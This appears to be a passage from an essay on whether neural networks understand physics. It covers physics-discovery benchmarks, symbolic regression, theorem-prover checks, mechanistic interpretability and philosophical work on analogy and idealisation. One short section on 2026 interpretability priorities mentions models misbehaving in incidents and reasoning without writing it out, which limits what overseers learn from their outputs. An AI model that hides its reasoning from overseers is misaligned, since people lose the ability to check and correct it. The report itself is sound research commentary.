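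*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test, using 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours so that a language model can't just recall the answer. In some, gravity weakens with distance in an unusual way, and others contain hidden particles. The model chooses where to place test particles, receives noisy records of how they move, and revises its ideas over several rounds. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words, and must do well on both to pass.

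The strongest of the eleven models tested passed about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. So by May 2026 the best language models could sometimes work out an unfamiliar law by running their own experiments, a task nobody had given the orbit networks. Newer models may do better. The orbit network's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a current language model can do with physics. It is more relevant to networks that learn only from measurements, like the one that predicts gas pressure.

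### Networks that fill in tables of physics data

Physics measurements are usually recorded in tables, and tabular foundation models are neural networks built for such data. They are trained to fill in missing entries in huge numbers of tables, and can then do the same for a new table without further training. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on data generated from 316 physics equations. They compared the models with six methods that must be trained separately on each table, including ordinary neural networks and Gaussian process regression.

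The tabular models generally did best, even after the researchers had tuned the other methods. Their lead held both within the range of the data and outside it, but it was narrower outside, where all the methods tended to fail in similar ways. Tenachi and colleagues found no sign that the equations had been in the models' training data. Most of the models were trained on artificial tables with random relationships between the columns, and none were trained on physical laws.

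In one test, Tenachi and colleagues gave the models 200 exact measurements of an oscillation that slowly dies away, like that of a weight on a spring, and asked them to continue it. All four followed the oscillation closely where they had data, but their predictions flattened out within about half a swing after the last measurement. A physicist who recognised the pattern could have continued it with a short formula.

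The models also overstated their uncertainty when the data followed a law exactly. Three of them give a range of likely values with each prediction, and an 80% range should contain the true value about 80% of the time. The ranges did so when the data contained noise. When the data were exact, the ranges were too wide and contained the true value more often, nearly 100% of the time for two of the models. The models were trained largely on artificial tables with random noise in every column, which may be why they treated exact data as noisy. But the third model was also trained on such tables and was less affected, so Tenachi and colleagues suggest that the way the models produce their ranges may also play a part.

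Finally, they looked for signs that the models use physical units. A physicist can learn a lot from units before taking any measurements. Suppose the time a pendulum takes to swing depends only on its length, its mass and the strength of gravity. The only way to combine these into a time is to take the square root of length divided by gravity, so the mass cannot matter, and one measurement fixes the remaining constant. If the models had used this kind of reasoning, the size of their errors should have depended on how far the units simplified a problem. Instead, it depended on the number of columns in the table. This counts against the models less than it might seem to, because the tables contained only numbers, and a physicist with the same unlabelled columns could not have used the units either.

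Larger networks that simulate physical systems have similar limits. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five designs across eight kinds of physical behaviour. It reports that more complex data, earlier training and greater size each helped in some conditions, but that none made the networks reliably accurate outside the conditions they had trained on.

### Understanding in fragments

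Freeborn offers an account of understanding that fits this mixture of success and failure. On his account, a system understands a particular property of something if it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system is an adequate model of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without just memorising examples.
- Fixed rules, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the thing.
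- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Understanding doesn't require the system to be conscious or to put anything into words. It comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position in the short term. Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. Carl Friedrich Gauss went further by treating gravity as a field that spreads out evenly from a point. At twice the distance, the field covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong.

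Freeborn also tested two small networks on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first takes a date and gives the planet's position in the sky. It reproduced the recorded positions, filled in positions for the dates between them, and captured the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. Freeborn counts this as a very limited understanding of how Mars appears to move. But the network has nothing that represents an orbit, so it can't be used to work out how far the orbit departs from a circle.

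The second network fits the size, shape, timing and orientation of an ellipse, and fixed geometry then turns these into positions in the sky. It found an orbital period of 687.05 days, close to the modern figure of about 687. It also found an eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, of 0.096, compared with a modern value of 0.093. The network could have fitted a circle, which has an eccentricity of zero, so it did learn from the data that the orbit is not circular. But it could not have discovered that planets move in ellipses, because Freeborn had built that in, as he acknowledges. This is like measuring a and b for a new gas after van der Waals has supplied the equation.

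Freeborn's conditions apply to one property at a time, so the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues can count as understanding where a planet will be next without understanding the force on it. This seems right, but his standard is low. A defender of the derivation view would say that neither of Freeborn's networks understands why Mars moves as it does. Freeborn does not claim that they do, and he sets aside the question of causes.

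He argues that networks often understand in fragments, learning many rules that each work in a limited range of cases instead of a few that work everywhere. Their internal quantities seldom match the natural ones, such as mass and distance. He gives three reasons. Large networks can fit data with a patchwork of rules, training tends to find a patchwork before anything more general, and once the errors are small, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork.

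Sometimes there is such pressure. Freeborn trained a network to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. It soon got the sums in its training data right, but failed on the others for a long time before suddenly getting nearly all of them right. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier research found that without the penalty, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely. Limiting the orbit network to two past positions may have worked in a similar way, by making it harder for the network to rely on ellipses.

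## Whether making a network readable gives understanding of the phenomenon

A network that works by a patchwork of rules may predict well while its users learn very little from it. Some researchers try to replace such a network with a short, readable equation, and others try to work out what the network computes. Both approaches have worked on small problems, but people can understand an equation or a network without understanding the phenomenon.

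### Searching for a short equation

Symbolic regression, the method that returned five wrong force laws for the orbit network, starts from data and a list of permitted symbols. A program combines the symbols into equations, tests how well each one fits the data, and repeatedly alters those that fit better. King describes an early example, BACON, which looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant across measurements, such as the product of pressure and volume in Boyle's law.

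As the line and the curve for the helium flask showed, a good fit is not enough to pick out an equation. Suppose that the flask's measured pressures are instead 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 7.9 bar at 100, 200, 300 and 400 K. With t again for the temperature in hundreds of kelvin, two candidates are:

P = 2t

P = 1.5 − 0.267t + t² − 0.133t³

The long equation goes through all four points, while the short one misses each by 0.1 bar. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program called PySR chooses between such equations. It sorts the candidates by length and scores each one by dividing the drop in error from the previous candidate by the increase in length. Here the simplest candidate is a constant pressure of 5 bar, with one symbol and an average squared error of 4.81. P = 2t has three symbols and lowers the error to 0.01, so it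 scores 4.8/2, or 2.4. The long equation removes the last 0.01 but needs 14 more symbols, so it scores only 0.0007. PySR would choose P = 2t, which has the form of the ideal gas law.

The preference for short equations is an inductive bias that needs a reason. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, takes it as an empirical fact that the equations governing physical systems have few terms and don't put one complicated function inside another. That rule would exclude most of the orbit network's five laws, such as the one that took the cosine of a cosine. But Rowan admits that scientists may also favour simple equations because they are easier to work with. There are also other reasonable ways to measure length and error. Lemos and colleagues treat PySR's output as a list of candidates for further experiments, and do not claim that PySR always finds the right equation.

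### A force law from the solar system

Lemos and colleagues used PySR on a network trained on data from the real solar system. The data gave the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three to check it.

For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network takes the distance and direction from one body to the other, along with one adjustable number per body, and outputs a force. The program adds up the forces on each body and divides by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. Training changes the network's weights and the bodies' numbers together until the accelerations match the data.

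PySR then searched for an equation that reproduced the pulls. Of the more than 100 million it tested, Newton's law of gravity scored best. The adjustable numbers for the bodies were rough estimates of their masses, with an average error of about 9%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the equation and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits had drifted away from the true ones after several months, but the equation with the new masses predicted the three remaining years as well as Newton's law does with the correct masses.

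Some mass estimates remained poor, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their orbits contain very little information about their masses.

Lemos and colleagues had settled a good deal in advance. They assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They also turned the whole system at random during training, so that the network would learn a law that works the same way in every direction. Finally, they gave the network the logarithms of the distances and masses, and had it output the logarithm of the force. In these terms Newton's law is a simple sum:

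log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

This is about the easiest kind of relationship for a network to fit. The data came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions from a model of the solar system that already includes gravity, so they were not raw observations.

Even with these assumptions, the network still had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Nothing in the design required the force to fall with the square of the distance, so finding that it does was a real result, though a much smaller one than Newton's, because he also had to work out the laws of motion. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and rightly argue that nobody can discover a theory without assumptions. But their assumptions included the ideas of force and mass, which are a large part of what a student of gravity has to understand. King says that researchers still do not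 know how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified.

### Checking an equation against a theory

Someone who holds the derivation view would want to know whether a fitted equation follows from anything. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks this. Symbolic regression first produces several equations that fit the data. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, then tries to derive each equation from axioms the user supplies.

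One of their cases concerns gas molecules that stick to a surface. The American chemist Irving Langmuir assumed that a surface has a fixed number of sites, S, each with room for one molecule. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate proportional to the pressure p and to the number of empty sites. They leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites, q. When the two rates are equal, Kp(S − q) = q, where K measures how readily molecules stick. Solving for q gives:

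q = SKp / (1 + Kp)

For measurements of methane on the mineral mica, the search produced these two equations, among others:

q = (p² + 2p − 1) / (0.00888p² + 0.118p)

q = p / (0.00927p + 0.0759)

The upper equation fits the data better, with a largest error of 4.9% compared with 12.6% for the lower one. But the lower one has Langmuir's form, and the prover derived it from his axioms, so its constants have a physical meaning. They imply that the surface holds at most 1/0.00927, or about 108, units of gas and is half full at a pressure of about 8.2. The prover ran out of time on the upper equation, which can't be right in general because it gives a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41.

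The system can also use fitted equations to test a theory. Cornelio and colleagues gave it measurements of how much moving clocks slow down, and replaced Einstein's axiom that the speed of light is constant with an older assumption that implies no slowing. None of the fitted equations was compatible with the altered theory.

A proof of this kind is only as good as its axioms. For data on isobutane gas sticking inside silicalite, a porous crystal, the prover confirmed an equation of Langmuir's form whose largest error was 51%. An equation of the form that follows from two kinds of site had a largest error of 10%, but the prover could not confirm the match in the time allowed. Requiring a derivation from the original axioms would have meant choosing the wrong equation.

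Strict derivation also fails when a constant in the equation is slightly off. For pairs of stars that orbit each other, the best equation matched Kepler's third law except that it had 0.9967 where the law has 1. No theorem prover can derive 0.9967 from Newton's axioms. Cornelio and colleagues therefore measure how far an equation is from a derivable one, both on the data and between the data points. By this measure, the equation with 0.9967 was never off by more than 0.2%. A much longer equation fitted the data more closely but had the wrong dependence on both masses and on the distance.

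Later systems combine the two steps in other ways. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) describes one that uses axioms and data together from the start, because AI-Descartes can reject a wrong equation but cannot correct it. According to *ERBench* (2026), the 2025 system AI-Newton needs no supplied axioms and builds a theory from particular findings.

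*AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a fitted equation is right but the theory is incomplete. Its system searches for a missing axiom that would make the equation derivable, provided everything can be written with whole-number powers. In the paper's example, the data give b²x² = az² and the known theory gives x² = ay², where y is unmeasured. Substituting for x² gives a(b²y² − z²) = 0, so the missing axiom could be z = by, z = −by or a = 0. The data fit all three.

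A scientist can often rule some of these out, for instance if a is a mass and so cannot be zero. But the example shows why a derivation that ends in the right equation may still be the wrong explanation. Sommerfeld and Dirac likewise derived the same formula for fine structure from different assumptions, so its accuracy could not show which of them was right.

### How a network predicts a swinging weight

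Other researchers leave the network as it is and try to work out the steps of its calculation, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) applied it to transformers that predict the motion of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. They trained 25 small transformers to take a list of the weight's position x and velocity v at regular intervals and predict the next pair.

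A physicist would calculate the motion with sines and cosines. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a network more likely to use a step-by-step method, and drew up a list of three. The one called the matrix exponential gets the next position and velocity from the current ones with four multipliers:

next x = x cos(ωs) + v sin(ωs)/ω

next v = −ωx sin(ωs) + v cos(ωs)

Here s is the time between readings and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ω is 1 and s is a quarter of a full bounce, the cosines are 0 and the sines are 1. A weight that starts at rest at x = 1 is therefore at x = 0 with a velocity of −1 at the next reading. The four multipliers stay the same throughout a list, so a network could compute them from the earlier readings and apply them to the last one. The other two methods estimate the next reading from rates of change and are accurate only for short intervals.

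Kantamneni and colleagues tested each method in four ways. They checked whether the numbers the method needs can be read from a network's internal values, whether more accurate networks represent those numbers better, and how much of the variation in the internal values those numbers account for. They also replaced some of a network's internal values with ones reconstructed from those numbers alone, and checked whether the network still predicted better than guessing.

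| Test | Matrix exponential | Taylor expansion | Linear multistep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers readable from internal values (best R²) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Variation accounted for (best case) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Networks that passed the replacement test | 18 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

The last test provides the best evidence because it changes the network instead of only looking for correlations. In another version of it, the researchers altered the interval or the speed of bouncing in the reconstructed values, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential. The traces of the other methods may be by-products, since values generated from the matrix exponential alone produced similar traces.

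This is good evidence for a narrow conclusion. Seven of the 25 networks failed the replacement test, and beating a guess is a low standard. The data contained no noise. When the researchers added friction, the share of variation that the matrix exponential accounted for fell from 0.78 to 0.16. They warn against assuming the result is general. They also could only have found a method on their list. If a network had used a calculation unknown to physicists, it would have done badly on all the tests, and the researchers would not have learned what it did.

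### Short proofs as a measure of understanding

Researchers can easily overestimate how well they understand a network, so they need a way to grade their explanations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using an explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the true one.

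Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Inspecting the networks suggested that they use a simple method, which is to give each number a weight that grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one, regardless of the order of the list, and then copy the number with the most weight.

Someone who knows nothing about a network's method can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. Knowing how its parts fit together makes most of these runs unnecessary, because if the network is right about certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about lists that mix them. Knowing more of the method shortens the proof further.

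| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the network | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is not exactly true. The networks' weights depend almost, but not quite, entirely on the size of the numbers. A proof that ignores the small remainder has to assume that it does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that the explanation described more exactly. In the clearest case, how exactly the explanation described each network accounted for about 41% of the differences between networks.

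Small errors in several parts of a network are a worse problem. They mostly cancel out in practice, but unless researchers can show why, the proof must assume that they all add up. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of less than a thousandth of one percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel that people could follow. If so, a nearly correct explanation of a network may be useless for a proof.

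*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. PySR's score does too, but it measures how well an equation fits the data, while this method measures how well people have explained the network. The method has so far revealed little about large models. Gross and colleagues tested it on a toy task, could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

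### Interpretability in late 2026

Large language models are far harder to explain than these small transformers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are doing better. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

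The change is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write. Anthropic also wants to know why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, which doesn't require a complete account of the network. Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

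Some researchers are more hopeful. An older image network had a neuron, one of its basic units, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many took such neurons as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes them mostly to the older network's design and to weak tools. With an improved design and the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also thinks people can now understand most neurons in very large language models, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

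testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds Goodfire's evidence interesting but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The post also recalls that one original aim of the field was to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. Knowing when each neuron is active in familiar text may not be enough for that.

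### From the model to the phenomenon

Suppose that all these methods worked perfectly. A short equation could still be a phenomenological law, as Balmer's was. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) reports equations for the orbit of Mars that a symbolic regression program called AI Feynman found. With the numbers rounded, one of them is:

r = 1 / (0.664 + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.0274 sin λ)

Here r is the planet's distance from the sun in astronomical units, and λ is its angle around the sun. The equation describes an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and its constants give an eccentricity of 0.093, the modern value. It is about as easy to read as Newton's law, but like Kepler's laws it contains no mass or force.

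Rowan distinguishes models that only summarise data from models that contain a mechanism, and argues that only some kinds of model can discover mechanisms and so predict well beyond the conditions they were fitted to. People can therefore test for a mechanism by trying a model on a new case. For example, the equation for Mars fails for Jupiter, whereas Newton's law works for both. The argument assumes that physical systems obey short differential equations, which is more plausible for heat and fluids than for diseases or economies.

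Newton's law explains why Mars moves in an ellipse but not why masses attract each other, which troubled Huygens. Rowan accepts that fundamental laws explain other things but have no explanation themselves. The force law that Lemos and colleagues recovered explains orbits but only describes gravity, so whether an equation is merely phenomenological depends partly on what a person wants to understand.

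An explanation of a network has a similar limit. If the oscillator study is right, we know how a transformer probably predicts the motion of a weight on a spring. The square of the angular frequency, ω², equals the spring's stiffness divided by the weight's mass, which is why a stiffer spring bounces faster. The transformer received only positions and velocities, so reading its internal values could not reveal that relation.

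A compact proof would not give understanding of the phenomenon either, since it requires an exact statement of the right answer for every input. That statement is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. For carbon dioxide, a chemist could prove that a network agrees with van der Waals's equation to within 1%, but nobody can write down the true pressure of the gas in every condition, so she would still need measurements to check the network against the gas itself.

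The researchers also knew the answers beforehand, so they recognised Newton's law, the matrix exponential and the rule for picking the largest number. With a phenomenon that nobody understands, they would have to interpret an unfamiliar equation or calculation without that knowledge.

Reading a network can still help people decide what to investigate. If the gas network had learned from the cylinders with safety valves, a chemist who could read its whole calculation would find a rule that caps the predicted pressure at exactly 60 bar for every gas, at every temperature. Reading the network would here reduce link uncertainty in a way that more measurements from the same cylinders could not. But the rule would look the same whether it came from the gases or from the equipment. She would suspect the equipment because she knows that molecules of different gases differ in size and in how strongly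 they attract each other, and she would have to examine a cylinder to find the valve.

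## What analogy and abstraction add to understanding

The chemist suspected the cylinders because gases differ from one another. But gases also have a lot in common, and people worked out much of what they share by comparing molecules with familiar objects and leaving out details that turned out not to matter.

### Molecules and billiard balls

Teachers often explain a gas by comparing its molecules to billiard balls. The British philosopher Mary Hesse used this comparison in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) to distinguish three parts of an analogy. The positive analogy consists of the shared properties. Balls and molecules both move in straight lines between collisions and push on whatever they hit. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the colours of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody yet knows to be shared or different.

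Hesse thought that scientists need the neutral analogy, meaning the properties of a model that may or may not hold for the phenomenon, to make new predictions. Clausius derived Boyle's law by treating gas molecules as moving points, which take up no room. Anyone who thinks of molecules as billiard balls has a reason to ask how much room they take up, and van der Waals's constant b accounts for this. The comparison doesn't suggest his other constant, a, which accounts for attraction between molecules, because billiard balls don't attract each other.

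It also fails for heat. Heating a gas of smooth, hard balls could only make them fly faster, so warming one mole by 1 K in a sealed flask should take 3R/2, or 12.5 joules. That is right for argon, whose molecules are single atoms. But nitrogen takes 20.8 joules and carbon dioxide about 29, because their molecules also rotate and vibrate. *Models in Science* points out that physicists had to restore such properties after stripping the balls of nearly everything except mass and motion. It questions whether the stripped-down version was still a model, since little remained but equations.

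### Matching relations

People who compare molecules to balls ignore the balls' colour and keep the collisions. The psychologist Dedre Gentner explained why in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). On Gentner's account, an analogy matches relations between objects, such as hitting, and leaves out attributes of single objects, such as colour. People also prefer relations that form a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. For example, balls that hit a wall push it, and faster balls push it harder. This whole chain applies to molecules, and none of it depends on colour.

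Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that objects correspond if they have the same role in the two systems. They don't have to look alike. In a comparison of the atom with the solar system, the electron corresponds to a planet because each orbits something heavier that attracts it.

Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults do tend to interpret analogies this way, and judge them sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations. This is evidence about how people judge analogies, and a well-connected analogy can still mislead them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a waterwheel. Heat drives the engine as it passes from hot to cold, much as water drives the wheel as it falls. He correctly concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. But he also wrongly assumed that all the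 heat comes out at the cold end, as the water does at the bottom of the wheel. The engine turns some of the heat into work.

Spotting the right relations takes knowledge of the subject. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), beginners group physics problems by the objects involved, such as blocks on slopes, while experts group them by the principle that solves them.

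### Removing what makes no difference

An analogy leaves out whatever the two systems don't share. Scientists also leave things out when they describe a single system. Abstraction means omitting detail without saying anything false, as when a scientist gives a gas's temperature but not the speed of each molecule. Idealisation means assuming something false, such as that molecules have no size.

In *Depth*, Strevens gives a procedure for deciding what an explanation can omit. He starts with a full causal account of an event and removes details, or makes them vaguer, until any further change would stop the account from implying that the event happened. What remains is the explanation. For example, if the pressure in a flask rose because someone heated it, the full account includes the path of every molecule, the shape of the flask and the exact rise in temperature. Together with the laws of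 mechanics, this account implies that the pressure rose. That conclusion still follows if the paths and the shape are removed and "from 300 K to 412 K" becomes "to a higher temperature". It no longer follows without the claim that heating made the molecules faster, so that claim has to stay.

The procedure needs a restriction, because adding alternatives with "or" can make almost any account vaguer. For example, "someone heated the flask or pumped in more gas" still implies that the pressure rose. Strevens therefore requires the final account to describe a single kind of causal process. He then has to say what counts as a single kind, which is not always obvious.

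The shorter account is deeper because it identifies what the rise in pressure depended on. Someone who understands it knows that the pressure would also have risen in a square flask or in one full of argon, which would be hard to see from a list of the molecules' paths. How much detail an account can leave out depends on what people want to explain. To explain why the pressure of carbon dioxide is 40 bar and not 50, they have to include the size of its molecules and the attraction between them.

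### One equation for every gas

Van der Waals's equation contains an abstraction that is hard to see in its usual form. It concerns the critical point, where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. For one mole, the equation is:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

At low temperatures, a graph of this pressure against volume has a dip and a hump. As the temperature rises they move closer together, and at the critical temperature they merge. The graph is level there, so its slope is zero, and the rate at which the slope changes is also zero. These two conditions give:

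RT/(V − b)² = 2a/V³

2RT/(V − b)³ = 6a/V⁴

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives (V − b)/2 = V/3, so V = 3b. Putting this back gives the temperature and then the pressure:

V_c = 3b, T_c = 8a/(27Rb), P_c = a/(27b²)

For carbon dioxide these come to 0.128 litres, 304 K and 74 bar. The temperature and pressure are right, but chemists usually calculate a and b from those two measurements, so the agreement isn't evidence for the equation. The volume is a real test, and the predicted value is too high, since the measured volume is 0.094 litres. The equation therefore also overestimates P_cV_c/RT_c, which it predicts is 3/8, or 0.375, for every gas but is about 0.27 for carbon dioxide.

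Now measure each quantity as a multiple of its critical value, with p = P/P_c, v = V/V_c and t = T/T_c. Substituting these into the equation gives:

(p + 3/v²)(3v − 1) = 8t

The constants a, b and R no longer appear, so the equation is the same for every gas. Van der Waals published this result, the law of corresponding states, in 1880. For example, carbon dioxide at 608 K and 148 bar and nitrogen at 252 K and 68 bar are both at twice their critical temperature and pressure, so each should take up the same multiple of its own critical volume.

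The law turned out to be more accurate than the equation it came from. The table compares two quantities that should be the same for all gases. One is the critical ratio, and the other is the temperature at which the effects of molecular size and attraction cancel, divided by the critical temperature.

| | Critical ratio | Crossover temperature / T_c |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waals's equation | 0.375 | 3.4 |
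| Argon | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| Nitrogen | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Oxygen | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| Methane | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.27 | 2.4 |

The equation is wrong about every gas in the table, but the values for argon, nitrogen, oxygen and methane nearly agree. Physicists later explained this agreement by showing that the law requires only that the force between two molecules change with distance in the same way in every gas, apart from one number for its strength and another for its range. Carbon dioxide fits less well because its molecules are long and thin. Since the law doesn't require hard balls or a constant b, Strevens's procedure would remove van der Waals's picture of the molecule.

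The law was also useful for gases that nobody had yet liquefied. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes compared measurements on helium gas with those on other gases and estimated helium's critical temperature at 5 to 6 K (the modern value is 5.2 K). He liquefied helium in 1908.

### Why details can stop mattering

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that some models explain a phenomenon despite being very unlike the real system. One of their examples is a computer model in which particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off each other by simple rules. No fluid is like that, but on a large scale the model flows like one. Batterman and Rice think that explaining why takes more than listing the features the model shares with water. People also need to know why those features are enough and why everything else about water is irrelevant.

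Gases near the critical point show what such an explanation adds. Just below the critical temperature, a liquid is only slightly denser than its vapour. According to van der Waals's equation, the difference, as a fraction of the critical density, is about 4(1 − t)^(1/2), where t is the temperature divided by the critical temperature. In 1945 the British chemist Edward Guggenheim showed that measurements on eight substances, including argon, nitrogen and methane, instead follow 3.5(1 − t)^(1/3). At 1% below the critical temperature, van der Waals's equation gives 0.40 and Guggenheim's formula gives 0.75.

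Later measurements put the power at about 0.33. As some magnets are heated towards the temperature at which their magnetism vanishes, it fades with almost the same power. The law of corresponding states can't explain this similarity, because it is about forces between gas molecules.

Physicists explained it in the 1970s with a method called renormalisation, which repeatedly replaces small groups of neighbouring parts with their average and tracks which details still affect the result. Near a critical point, almost the only details that still matter are the number of dimensions of space and the kind of quantity that varies. Fluids and these magnets share both. Batterman and Rice consider this demonstration to be the explanation.

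The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same class is a shared feature, so their account may not differ much from the ones they reject. He also pointed out that the relation works in both directions. If the grid model explains the flow of water because both belong to one class, then water should also explain the grid model, which nobody believes. Lange's objections count against the claim that such models explain in a special way, but not against the renormalisation argument, from which people learn something about fluids that they couldn't learn by measuring a single fluid.

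### Useful falsehoods

People learn from the grid model and from van der Waals's hard balls even though they know these descriptions are false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks this is normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that many of the greatest achievements of science and art make sense only as attempts at understanding rather than knowledge. In *True Enough* (2017) she calls the ideal gas a felicitous falsehood. A sample card in a paint shop shows the colour a wall will have, and customers ignore that the card is small and made of cardboard. The ideal gas similarly shows a pattern that real gases share, and its users ignore that its molecules have no size. Elgin doesn't see this falsehood as a defect to remove later. Physicists have had better equations for 150 years but have kept the ideal gas, because the corrections would obscure the pattern.

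Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue in *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019) that the false parts of an idealisation are only convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. This seems right for the ideal gas. A student who uses the model well learns that pressure is nearly proportional to temperature in a thin gas, and that molecular size hardly matters there. Both are true, and she could have learned them from van der Waals's equation with more effort.

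On the use view, though, the effort matters. If the true version is too complicated for anyone to reason with, people who have only that version will understand less than those who have the false one. Sullivan and Khalifa could answer that this reflects people's limitations, not a fact about gases.

### A network with a label for each gas

The network in *If Van der Waals was a neural network* receives each gas's name as a label instead of the van der Waals constants *a* and *b*. It therefore starts training with no information that nitrogen is more like argon than like steam, and it can't predict anything about methane if methane wasn't in its training data. A chemist who knows the law of corresponding states can estimate methane's volume in most conditions from only its critical temperature and pressure, 191 K and 46 bar.

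The network might still learn some of what gases have in common. Engineers usually represent a label as a list of adjustable numbers, which are set during training along with the network's other weights. With data on enough gases, those numbers could work like the two scales in the law. An engineer could then add methane by adjusting only methane's list to fit a few measurements. She could test whether the network had learned the law by checking whether two numbers per gas were enough and whether its predictions for different gases matched after rescaling.

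An experiment with puzzles suggests that this could happen. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,600 puzzles that each require working out a rule for changing a grid of coloured squares. Each puzzle had its own label, which the network represented as a list of numbers. After training, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar lists. A puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 86% of comparisons, against 50% by chance.

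But the network solved only 18% of new grids when it was given three examples of each puzzle. When Mondorf and colleagues gave it 24, it solved 77%. So a network can learn similarities between cases that its designers labelled separately, and still not learn enough about each case to solve it.

### Whether abstractions are made for people

The essay about van der Waals argues that scientific abstractions are flawed in ways that suit humans, and that algorithms might do better with abstractions designed for them. For instance, a physicist may want to record that a crystal changed from one lattice type to another, but a program might learn more from the original microscope images.

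*The Transmitter*'s essay "Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?" gives a reason to expect such a difference. Scientists compress what they know into short theories so they can run them in their heads. In the 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables. AI models can hold far more, so their internal models can be far less compressed. According to the essay, compression also lets an idea move to a new field. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that some brain cells respond to edges at particular angles later inspired a type of network that recognises images.

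The law of corresponding states suggests that the claim is partly right. People prefer one short equation to a large table because their memories are limited, and a machine could manage with the table. But two numbers are nearly enough to describe how argon differs from methane, and that is a fact about the gases. Any learner that uses it needs fewer measurements of a new gas, however large its memory. Machines would have less use for abstraction only if they had plenty of data on every case.

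A recent result offers some evidence that compact descriptions are useful to machines too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions. The model wrote each game's workings as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves. However, it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its shorthand is weak evidence of what a machine would invent by itself.

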